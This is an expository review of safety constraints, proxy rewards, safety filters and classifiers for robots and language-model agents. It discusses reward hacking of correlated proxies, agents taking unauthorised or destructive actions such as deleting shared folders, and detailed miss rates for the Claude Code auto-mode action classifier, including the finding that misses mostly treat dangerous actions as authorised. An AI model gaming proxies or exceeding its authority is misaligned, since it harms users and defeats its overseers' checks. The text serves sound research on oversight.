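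One response is to keep adjusting the threshold while the system runs. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that when conditions may change in any way, such methods can guarantee only an average error rate over time. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) apply the idea to a controller that switches to a safer policy when the learned safety value of the next action is too low. After each step, the controller compares the value it predicted with the value it computes from the new observation. It switches sooner after unexpectedly bad results and later after a run of accurate predictions. In two simulated driving tasks, this led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold.

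The guarantee limits the long-run share of steps on which the learned safety value turns out worse than the controller allowed for. Both values in the comparison come from the same learned model, so a hazard missing from that model produces no error and leaves the threshold unchanged.

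## Training an agent against a learned cost

Designers can use a learned cost in two ways. They can train the agent to keep its total cost within a budget, or they can leave the policy unchanged and add a *run-time filter*, a program that checks each proposed action and replaces any that looks too dangerous.

Training with a constraint can change the agent's whole plan. For example, a hospital robot can learn to set off ten minutes later to avoid the lunch trolleys, which no check on single actions would achieve. The trained policy also needs no extra software. However, the constraint limits only the average cost, and the trained policy may still exceed that limit. A filter checks every step and works with any policy, including a person steering by remote control. But it needs a safe action to substitute, and it has to detect danger early enough for that action to help.

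*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a safety filter with a training penalty on simulated machines, where an agent chose how long to wait between control signals. The filter overrode every choice that a test predicted would break the safety limit, so its violation rate was zero by construction. That rate counts only violations the test predicts, so it isn't evidence that the test was right. Agents trained with a penalty for the same predicted events still broke the limit. On a simulated drone, the violation rate was 35% for the best version of the agent and 59% for the final one.

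### The Lagrange-multiplier method

The most common training method puts a price on cost and adjusts the price until the agent meets the budget. The price $\lambda$ is called the *Lagrange multiplier*, and the agent maximises

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

where $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the policy's average total reward and cost, and $d$ is the budget. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out the training loop:

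1. Run the current policy for a batch of trajectories and estimate its average cost $\hat J_C$.
2. Raise the multiplier if the estimate is over the budget and lower it if the estimate is under, but never below zero: $\lambda_{\text{new}}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda+K_I(\hat J_C-d)\big)$, where $K_I$ is a step size.
3. Change the policy slightly in the direction that increases $J_R-\lambda J_C$, dividing the change by $1+\lambda$ so that a high price doesn't cause huge steps.
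4. Repeat with the new policy.

Suppose the hospital allows 0.02 collisions per run, each delivery earns 1 point, and $K_I$ is 100. The first batch averages 0.095 collisions, so the multiplier rises from 0 to 7.5, and one collision now cancels the reward from 7.5 deliveries. The second batch averages 0.06, so the multiplier rises by 4 to 11.5. The third averages 0.01, which is below the limit, so the multiplier falls by 1 to 10.5.

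The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it reacts late. In the example, it was still rising after collisions had begun to fall, and it will stay high for several batches after the robot meets the budget. Once it drops far enough, collisions can exceed the budget again. Stooke and colleagues saw such overshoot or oscillation in most of their simulated robot tasks. A much larger step size removed the oscillation, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward.

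Their solution, taken from control engineering, sets the multiplier from the running total, the current excess and the latest increase in cost. The current excess makes the multiplier respond at once, and the latest increase lets it respond before the agent crosses the limit. This removed most of the oscillation with little loss of reward. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises the approach with a controller that also estimates outside disturbances.

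Stooke and colleagues also rescale the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. This is especially useful for learned costs, whose scale is arbitrary. Without the rescaling, a fitting procedure that produces costs ten times as large would need a multiplier ten times smaller, and a step size that worked before might no longer work. With it, training went almost identically when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1 or by 10.

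A policy whose average cost is well under budget can still exceed that budget in many individual runs. In one simulated navigation task in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent with a budget of 25 had an average cost of 15.7, but about 18% of its runs went over 25, with an average cost of 42.5 among those runs.

#### Which cost should set the price

Some agents train mostly on runs imagined by a world model, so designers can set the multiplier from either imagined or real cost. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, compared the two on simulated battles, where the cost was the number of units lost, and on simulated robots with a speed limit. The world model underestimated the real cost in 17 of 18 training runs, by about a third in the two main settings. A multiplier set from imagined cost would therefore stop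 rising too soon.

They recommend setting the multiplier from real cost. In one battle task, this raised the multiplier from 0.22 to 0.54 and reduced average losses from 2.5 units to 2.1, but results varied by about 0.4 between runs, so the reduction could be due to chance. A multiplier fixed at 5 was too high, and the agents avoided combat and never won.

Using the real cost to update the multiplier helps only if the agent's own cost model correctly identifies which actions cause that cost. Shmueli and Shperberg give an example in which the cost model fails to identify an unsafe action. The real cost stays over the budget, so the multiplier rises without limit, but the agent keeps taking the unsafe action because the cost model does not predict a lower cost for any alternative.

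### Why training magnifies label errors

The hospital robot can reach a ward by the corridor or by a short cut through the isolation ward. Suppose 10% of corridor runs end in a visible collision, and 40% of short-cut runs spread contamination that the cameras can't show. Neither route causes the other kind of harm. The robot's initial policy, copied from staff, takes the short cut on 5% of runs. Collisions occur on $0.95\times10\%=9.5\%$ of runs and contamination on $0.05\times40\%=2\%$, so 11.5% of runs cause harm.

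The designers now train the robot to have visible incidents on at most 2% of runs. If $x$ is the share of runs through the short cut, they require

$$0.10\,(1-x)\le 0.02,\quad\text{so}\quad x\ge 0.8$$

The robot can meet the limit only by sending at least 80% of its runs through the isolation ward.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Runs through the short cut | 5% | 80% |
| Runs with a visible collision | 9.5% | 2% |
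| Runs with unseen contamination | 2% | 32% |
| Runs with either harm | 11.5% | 34% |
| Share of harmful runs that the labels catch | 83% | 6% |

The labels still flag every collision and no contaminated runs, but training has replaced collisions with contaminated runs. In a validation study on the original policy, the labels would have flagged 83% of harmful runs, and the designers might reasonably have gone ahead with training.

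The short cut is also faster, so the reward gives the robot no reason to stop at 80%. If it always takes the short cut, 40% of runs cause harm. The example assumes that the robot can't make the corridor safer. If it could also reach 2% by driving slowly, training would still favour the short cut, because driving slowly takes longer.

A better measurement of harm makes things worse if it is used only to set the multiplier. Suppose the hospital swabs the wheels and sets the multiplier from all the harm it finds, but the policy still learns from the camera-based cost. Total harm is over 2%, so the multiplier rises. This penalizes visible collisions more heavily and pushes more runs onto the short cut, which increases contamination and raises the multiplier again. The learned cost has to include the swab results as well.

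A run-time filter using the same camera labels would result in far less harm. If it prevented four out of five corridor collisions by braking, and the designers didn't retrain the policy, visible collisions would fall to 1.9% of runs. Contamination would stay at 2%, for a total of 3.9% instead of 34%. This advantage can disappear if the policy keeps learning with the filter in place. Braking makes the corridor slower, which adds an incentive to take the short cut, much as the Road Runner agent found the corner that its Blocker failed to guard. In general, training an agent against a detector can make the detector less informative.

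### Proxies that stop tracking the goal

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this failure. The *base policy* is the behaviour designers had in mind when they chose a measure of success. A *correlated proxy* is a reward whose correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is *hackable* if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

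One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times, because under ordinary driving journeys get shorter as average speed rises. Agents trained to raise average speed learned to block the motorway's slip roads. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

The hospital's camera labels fit the definition if a cost counts as a negative reward and each run's outcome counts as one observation. The correlation between recorded and actual harm is 0.90 under the original policy and 0.20 after training. It is high at first because most runs use the corridor, where the records are exactly right. But the policy only chooses the route, and whether a particular corridor run ends in a collision is largely luck. The correlation across runs can therefore be high even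 though the labels rank the two routes in the wrong order.

Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere, which still ranks every output correctly. Similarly, if the hospital's reviewers wrongly flagged 1% of runs on both routes, the errors would give the robot no reason to prefer either route. Errors become dangerous when they favour behaviour that the agent can choose more often.

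Recent experiments on language models show that training on a proxy can make a model worse at the real goal. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model to satisfy lists of marking criteria for medical answers. Its true score on a different set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training on a proxy for good legal reasoning lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points. Of 320 test questions, 141 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, while the answers became longer and cited more sources. Accuracy was already falling between steps 15 and 45 of 476, so stopping a little early would not have helped much.

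### Staying close to a trusted policy

If a proxy is reliable only around the base policy, designers can penalise the agent for moving away from it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\tilde R$ are the changes in average true reward and proxy reward relative to the base policy, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of those rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared term $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It grows quickly when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely did. If training keeps the right-hand side above zero, the average true reward must have improved.

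In the hospital, moving any share of runs from the corridor to the short cut gives a penalty about six times as large as the gain in the proxy. An agent trained on the right-hand side of the bound would therefore keep the original mix of routes, and harm would stay at 11.5%. But the designers need to know that $r$ is 0.90, which they can learn only from something like the swabs. If they trusted the cameras completely, they would set $r$ to 1 and the penalty would be zero.

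Laidlaw and colleagues tested the remedy on four realistic tasks. Their penalty compares visits to states and actions, whereas the usual penalty for language models compares the probabilities of individual actions using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Each number is a true reward, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | With action penalty | With visit penalty | Trained on true reward |
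|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic controls | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Comparing the states each policy visits can reveal differences that comparing their actions can miss. In insulin dosing, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives single replies, the two comparisons are equivalent, so the small gain there comes from using chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence.

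The penalty prevented disaster in every task, but the improvement it allowed varied widely. For insulin, it delivered 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward, and for pandemic controls only 11%. The table reports each method at its best penalty strength, chosen using the true reward. A team with only labels couldn't choose it this way, though the visit penalty worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

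#### How far more labels let the agent move

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should be allowed to move for a given amount of data. In a simplified model, they prove that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to fit the reward and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimisation brings no more improvement and may reduce it. Doubling the safe distance therefore means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

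In experiments, they trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best improvement grew about as slowly as the theory predicts, although a plain $\log M$ curve fitted the smallest model's results almost as well. The pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong at random.

In these experiments, a larger model supplied all the labels and defined the true reward, so the results concern having too few labels or noisy ones. More of the hospital's camera labels would not let the robot move further from its starting policy.

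### Labelling the current policy's runs

Designers can also collect new labels as the agent changes. In *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023) have a labeller sort a batch of runs from each new policy. Good runs stay within the limit and earn a high reward, while bad runs break the limit or earn too little. The agent then learns to make good runs more likely and bad ones less likely. The method needs no numerical cost. Hoang et al. prove that if a labeller can identify every run that breaks the limit, a policy that never produces such runs satisfies the constraint. They acknowledge that no such policy may exist, since chance can make a run bad under any policy.

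The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that repeatedly retraining reward models on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round.

In the hospital, the fresh labels would have to come from swabs, which would expose the short cut quickly because training has made contamination so common. If the hospital swabbed 50 random runs of the original policy, it would find one contaminated run on average, with a 36% chance of finding none. In 50 runs of the trained policy, it would find 16 on average. A small number of expensive swabs is therefore much more informative after each round of training than before the first. The hospital should run the new policy on a few dozen supervised trips before using it on every ward, because a contaminated wheel may have spread contamination before a swab detects it.

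### Adding a margin for uncertainty

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key cause of violations during training and raises the estimates in dangerous regions. A more general precaution is to add a margin to the estimated cost wherever the estimate is uncertain.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine such a margin with a fallback. Their method, SOOPER, learns a model of how actions change the state, and the model also estimates its own uncertainty $\sigma$. The method then replaces the cost $c$ at each step with

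$$c+\lambda_{\text{p}}\,\sigma$$

where $\lambda_{\text{p}}$ sets the degree of caution. Designers must also supply a conservative policy that they trust. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost already incurred on the run to a cautious estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the action and then hands over to the trusted policy. If the total reaches the budget, the trusted policy takes over immediately.

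Suppose the budget is 10, the robot has used 4, and the cautious estimate for the rest of the run is 5. The total is 9, so the robot may continue. If it had already used 6, with the same estimate, the total would be 11 and the trusted policy would take control. The agent trains in a simulation that ends each run at the handover and gives the agent the reward the trusted policy is expected to earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid handovers whenever it can safely do better on its own.

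Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER satisfies the constraint in every training episode with high probability, and in their tests it was safer and collected more reward than competing methods. The proof requires a safe trusted policy, smooth dynamics and uncertainty estimates that contain the true values. It also assumes that the agent observes the true cost. The margin accounts for uncertainty about where an action leads, but not for labels that may misdescribe the harm.

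Designers could add a second margin for the learned cost by fitting several cost models and penalising disagreement among them. This would help in parts of the hospital with few labels, but not with the short cut, because every model would rate it as safe.

The size of the margin is also hard to justify from theory. Shmueli and Shperberg derived a margin that would guarantee that an agent that is safe over 14 imagined steps is also safe over 14 real ones. But if the world model's average error in predicting the next state exceeded 0.16, measured by total variation distance, this margin was larger than the biggest possible gap between imagined and real safety. They couldn't show that the error was below 1, which is the maximum for that distance.

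### Latent safety filters

A filter that reacts only to visible failure would act too late to save the bag of sweets, so the filter that Nakamura and colleagues built looks ahead. Its world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers $z$, the *latent state*, and predicts how each action would change it. The failure classifier $\ell(z)$ is positive for safe states and negative for failures. The filter then learns a value

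$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. The value is the worst safety score that the robot will meet if it does its best from now on. A negative value means that failure is inevitable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Before each action, the filter predicts the next state. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest value. In one simulated run, a robot knocked over two blocks. The classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they finished falling, but the value had already turned negative at step 14.

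The task was to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. An agent trained with a penalty for toppling still toppled them in 36% of 50 runs, and adding the look-ahead filter reduced this to 20%. Nakamura and colleagues also tested a filter based on the estimated probability of failure, as in constrained decision problems. It reduced toppling to 22%, but only at a setting where the robot failed to finish 70% of its runs. In a test with real sweets, the look-ahead filter cut spills by 64% for a policy that lifted the bag by the wrong end, and it did not interfere with a good policy.

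#### Rejecting unfamiliar states

Errors in the world model can mislead the filter. In one test in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, a world model trained without examples of a car entering a forbidden zone predicted that the car would jump to a safe place instead. These errors also affect the filter's substitute actions, because picking the action the model rates safest favours actions whose danger the model underestimates.

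The paper's method, UNISafe, treats an unfamiliar prediction as a failure in its own right. If several predictors disagree strongly about the next state, the filter gives that state a negative value and steers the agent away from it early. Conformal calibration on familiar recordings sets the disagreement threshold, which limits false alarms but not misses.

On a similar block task with 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

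| | Block toppled | Task completed safely | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 58% | 0% |
| Filter for known failures | 30% | 68% | 7% |
| Filter that also rejects unfamiliar states | 20% | 72% | 38% |

The filter that rejected unfamiliar states reduced failures by a third compared with the ordinary filter, but it overrode more than a third of the robot's steps. On a real robot playing Jenga, it also prevented more collapses than the ordinary filter in replays of 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down.

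The filter can even use unfamiliarity in place of labels. In a simple driving test, the training data contained 1,000 safe runs and no failures, yet the filter still identified most of the unsafe region because the car had never been there. But the hospital's short cut would pass both of the filter's checks, because it is familiar from one in twenty of the original policy's runs and no recording of it shows a failure.

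If the infection-control team later identifies the short cut as a hazard, correcting the filter may be quicker than correcting the policy. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a latent filter that can be given an image of something to avoid at run time. It is trained using images from the robot's own recordings as example constraints. A hospital could give such a filter a photograph of the isolation ward's entrance and have the robot avoid it that day, without collecting new labels or retraining the policy.

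## Safety labels for language-model agents

A program that writes text, runs code or uses online tools fits the same scheme as the hospital robot. Its state is the text so far, including the user's request and its tools' output. Its action is the next word, reply or command. Designers can again train a constraint into the policy or add a filter that checks each output. Most of the hazards depend on what words mean or what a user has permitted. No one can write these conditions as a formula, so designers rely on labels from the start.

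### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Ordinary RLHF asks people which of two replies is better overall. When a user asks for something dangerous, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, so each labeller has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers judged the two separately. They marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked replies to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

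Labellers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.0% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of the safety comparisons, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. When researchers checked a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels and fewer than 80% of the overall preferences. The gain is modest, since labellers still disagreed on about a third of the safety comparisons.

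The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safe/unsafe labels together train a cost model $C$. For each pair of replies, the cost model minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful reply, $y_l$ is the less harmful one, and $s$ is $+1$ for a reply labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled harmless. The first term pushes the score of the more harmful reply above that of the less harmful one. The other two terms, as in PbCRL, push the scores of harmful replies above zero and those of harmless replies below it.

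Ideally, every reply would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues considered that too hard to enforce by reinforcement learning, so they required only that

$$\mathbb{E}[C(y)]+d\le 0$$

where $d$ is a margin that the designers choose. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this during training. Like any limit on an average, it tolerates some harm. With a margin of 1, nine refusals with a cost of −2 can offset one harmful reply with a cost of 8.

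Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. In each round they collected new replies and labels, and from the second round they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful replies. On a set of mostly risky test prompts, the share of replies that crowdworkers marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final model above the original by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

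Two further tests support the design. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed exchange rates between reward and cost, and none balanced the two as well as the adjustable multiplier. When they replaced the cost model with the output of a safe/unsafe classifier, harmlessness improved much less. The rankings apparently carried information about degrees of harm that the binary labels lacked. However, crowdworkers both supplied the training labels and judged the final model, so the 2.45% measures how well training reproduced their standard. It would not reflect a kind of harm outside the 14 categories.

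#### What later methods changed

Later researchers have kept the separate labels but used them differently. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) supplies a dataset with both kinds of preference and reports that models tuned on the two together did better on both measures. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) keeps the cost model but judges each reply separately, counting it as safe only if its cost is at most 0. Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. To address this, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds constraints that should hold with high confidence.

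Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remove the fitted reward and cost models because, they argue, both can be misspecified, overfit, or become unreliable as the policy changes. Their algorithms instead estimate differences between conversations directly from people's answers. If 73% of evaluators call one conversation safer than another, and answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the first is about 1 unit safer, because $\ln(0.73/0.27)\approx 1$. People also judge single conversations as harmful or harmless, and those answers set the multiplier. The method handles conversations of any length, whereas Safe RLHF handled only single replies.

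Liu, Kline and Wei prove that their algorithms converge to the best policy that satisfies the constraint. The proof assumes a known formula linking harm to people's answers. The method uses new human labels at every training step, so it avoids errors in fitting the labels but requires many more of them.

### Labels generated from written rules

Developers can write down what they want to forbid and have a language model produce labeled examples, instead of asking people to label thousands of replies. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this approach at Anthropic to stop the company's models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

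1. **Write the rules.** The list, which Anthropic calls a constitution, covers permitted content as well as forbidden content. The rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
2. **Draft examples.** A language model trained to be helpful, without the usual safety training, writes queries in every category and then harmful and harmless answers to them.
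3. **Clean and vary them.** Another model removes accidental refusals. Translation and paraphrasing turn each example into several, and an automated search adds examples of attempts to get round safeguards.
4. **Train the classifiers.** Developers add a pool of ordinary harmless queries and fine-tune one language model to check what users write and another to check the replies.

The label comes from the instruction that produced the example, so no one has to judge the example. If the developers change a rule, they can generate a new dataset without recruiting anyone. But the drafting model may misapply a rule, and the dataset will have no examples of a hazard that is missing from the list.

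*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier whose weights anyone can download, follows the same plan. Its rules name both the harm to block and the legitimate uses to preserve, such as journalism and support for victims. A topic label like "violence" can't separate these, because it applies to both. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses much more detailed rules. Its document on harassment alone is more than 300 lines long, and a language model reads all of it before labelling each conversation. The labels then depend less on a labeller's own idea of harassment, which makes them more consistent, but they can still be wrong if the document is wrong.

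#### Stopping a reply halfway

The classifier for replies has to act while the text is still appearing, but each training label describes a finished reply. Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict the final label from every partial reply. This resembles the way RLSF copies a segment's label to every step, and it has the same weakness. If two replies share a harmless opening and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, the copied labels push the classifier towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening.

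Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, changed how much each position counts. If $\bar z_t$ is the classifier's score at position $t$, averaged over the last 16 tokens (words or parts of words), the weight is

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With $\tau=1$ and scores of −4, −4 and 2, the third position gets 99.5% of the weight. The classifier can then call the opening harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless reply, the same weighting punishes a single confident alarm heavily, which is appropriate because one alarm stops the whole reply.

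#### False alarms and computing costs

Sharma and colleagues' first prototype refused too many harmless requests. A later version blocked more than 95% of a separate set of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by checking in two stages. A *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum of the model's own internal signals, monitors every conversation with almost no extra computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide. This pair works better than two ordinary classifiers because the probe and the classifier share fewer mistakes. The table compares this production system with earlier designs. A serious failure is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five target questions.

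| System | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused | Serious failures found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

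The drop in compute is large and clear, but the improvement in false alarms is smaller than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The production system refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it. These figures include correct refusals, so the false-alarm rate must be somewhat lower. The last two rows record only six failures between them, too few to show that the final system is more robust than the one above it.

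### Judging whole agent runs

Checking only an agent's replies can miss unsafe actions it takes along the way. An assistant might delete a shared folder, then finish with a polite and accurate summary of the user's meeting. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, therefore uses classifiers that assess an entire run and classify it as unsafe if any step was unsafe. They also label where the risk came from, how the agent went wrong, and what harm could follow. For example, these labels might be a malicious web page, a command run without the user's consent, and a loss of money.

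Unsafe runs of real agents are scarce, so most datasets use artificial ones. For *RePolicy* (2026), a language model writes the complete run, including the user's request, the agent's commands and the results the tools return. Filters then remove impossible sequences, unsupported labels and near-duplicates. Each run comes with the policy that applies to it, because the label "unsafe" alone doesn't show which requirement the agent broke. Collecting data this way harms no one, but the invented tool results, like a robot's imagined clips, may differ from what would really happen. A deletion that looks harmless in the text might have destroyed a colleague's work on a real server.

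Other datasets record agents working with simulated tools. *DRAFT* (2026) describes an earlier collection, R-Judge, whose runs average only two or three turns. About half are unsafe, a far larger share than in ordinary use, so accuracy on it is a poor guide to how many alarms would be correct in practice. People wrote a description of the danger for each unsafe run.

Four datasets from 2026 report how much labellers agree. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) uses automatically generated scenarios. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long computer tasks with mock tools. *AgentBoundary* (2026) scores agents' helpfulness separately from the risk of their tool calls. *ATBench* (2026) requires the same three-part diagnosis as AgentDoG.

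| Dataset | Human labelling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | Two people judged each of 160 runs safe or unsafe | The two agreed on 80.0% |
| *LPS-Bench* | Two people judged 216 runs against a written criterion for each case | A model judge matched 202 of 210 consensus labels |
| *AgentBoundary* | People repeated scores on 128 groups of runs | Exact agreement was 91.5% on tool risk and 49.6% on helpfulness |
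| *ATBench* | Three graduate students diagnosed 50 unsafe runs | They matched the final labels 84.7% of the time on both source and harm |

The figures aren't directly comparable, but the written criteria in LPS-Bench probably explain much of its high agreement, because they specify exactly what would count as unsafe in each case. In ForesightSafety-SAGE, labellers had to judge for themselves whether the agent had respected the authority and limits stated in the conversation. A model judge agreed with individual labellers there 78.1% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. Better models can't raise that figure much unless "unsafe" is defined more clearly.

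In AgentBoundary, counting scores one point apart as agreement raises the agreement rate from 49.6% to 68.2% for helpfulness, but only from 91.5% to 91.7% for tool risk. Labellers rarely disagreed about risk, but when they did, their scores were nearly always more than one point apart. Averaging a "dangerous" score with a "harmless" one would give "somewhat risky", a judgement neither labeller made.

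#### Unfamiliar tools and unfamiliar harms

AgentDoG's classifiers outperformed earlier ones on three benchmarks. Several models voted on the labels in AgentDoG's test set, and people settled disputed cases. The test set contains tools that the classifiers did not see in training, so it is a useful test of whether a classifier has merely memorised the names of risky tools. It is a weaker test of whether a classifier recognises unfamiliar harms, because the same list of risk sources, failures and harms guided both training and testing. Researchers could test that by leaving a whole category of harm out of the training data and measuring how many of its cases the classifier catches.

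Classifiers are also much worse at diagnosing failures than at detecting them. On ATBench, the best model identified how the agent had gone wrong in only 16.5% of cases. Ambiguous categories account for some of the errors, but people did far better. Developers need this diagnosis to repair an agent, but would be unwise to rely on a model for it yet.

### Approving or blocking single actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user to approve each command that might do damage. Users approved 93% of these requests, often without much thought. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that makes this decision for the user. Reading files and editing the current project need no check. Every other action, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier before it runs.

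The classifier is a language model that applies more than twenty written rules, such as rules against destroying data or sending it outside the organisation. Its input is the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway its decision, and tool results because they may contain malicious instructions. The first of its two stages gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If the first stage blocks a command, the second reasons about the case and can reverse the decision.

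Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. A false alarm does little harm here, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 17% of blocks would stop a dangerous action, but the interruptions might be tolerable.

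The miss rate is three times as high on real actions as on invented ones. The two sets contain different kinds of danger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using invented data, but it is a reason not to rely on such data alone. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for real actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out damage that no one noticed.

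In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The label therefore depends on what a request authorises, and reasonable people may disagree about that. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. Giving the classifier the agent's explanations and the tool results worsened its performance. Giving it only the commands reduced misses but led it to block things the user had plainly asked for.

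Auto mode did far worse in a separate stress test of 128 scenarios, which varied how much an action could affect and how sensitive the system was. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and raised false alarms on 19.8% of the others. Some of the missed actions never went to the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions it did check. Auto mode's miss rate was 5.7%, 17% and 81% in different tests, so it depends strongly on which actions the testers choose and what they count as permission.

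#### Comparing the classifier with human approval

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends partly on how well people would do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

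Adding the human check to the classifier would have helped very little, since people caught only six commands that the classifier had allowed. But the testers were not working on their own projects and risked no loss, so careful engineers would probably do better on their own systems. Anthropic still recommends human review for risky changes to live infrastructure.

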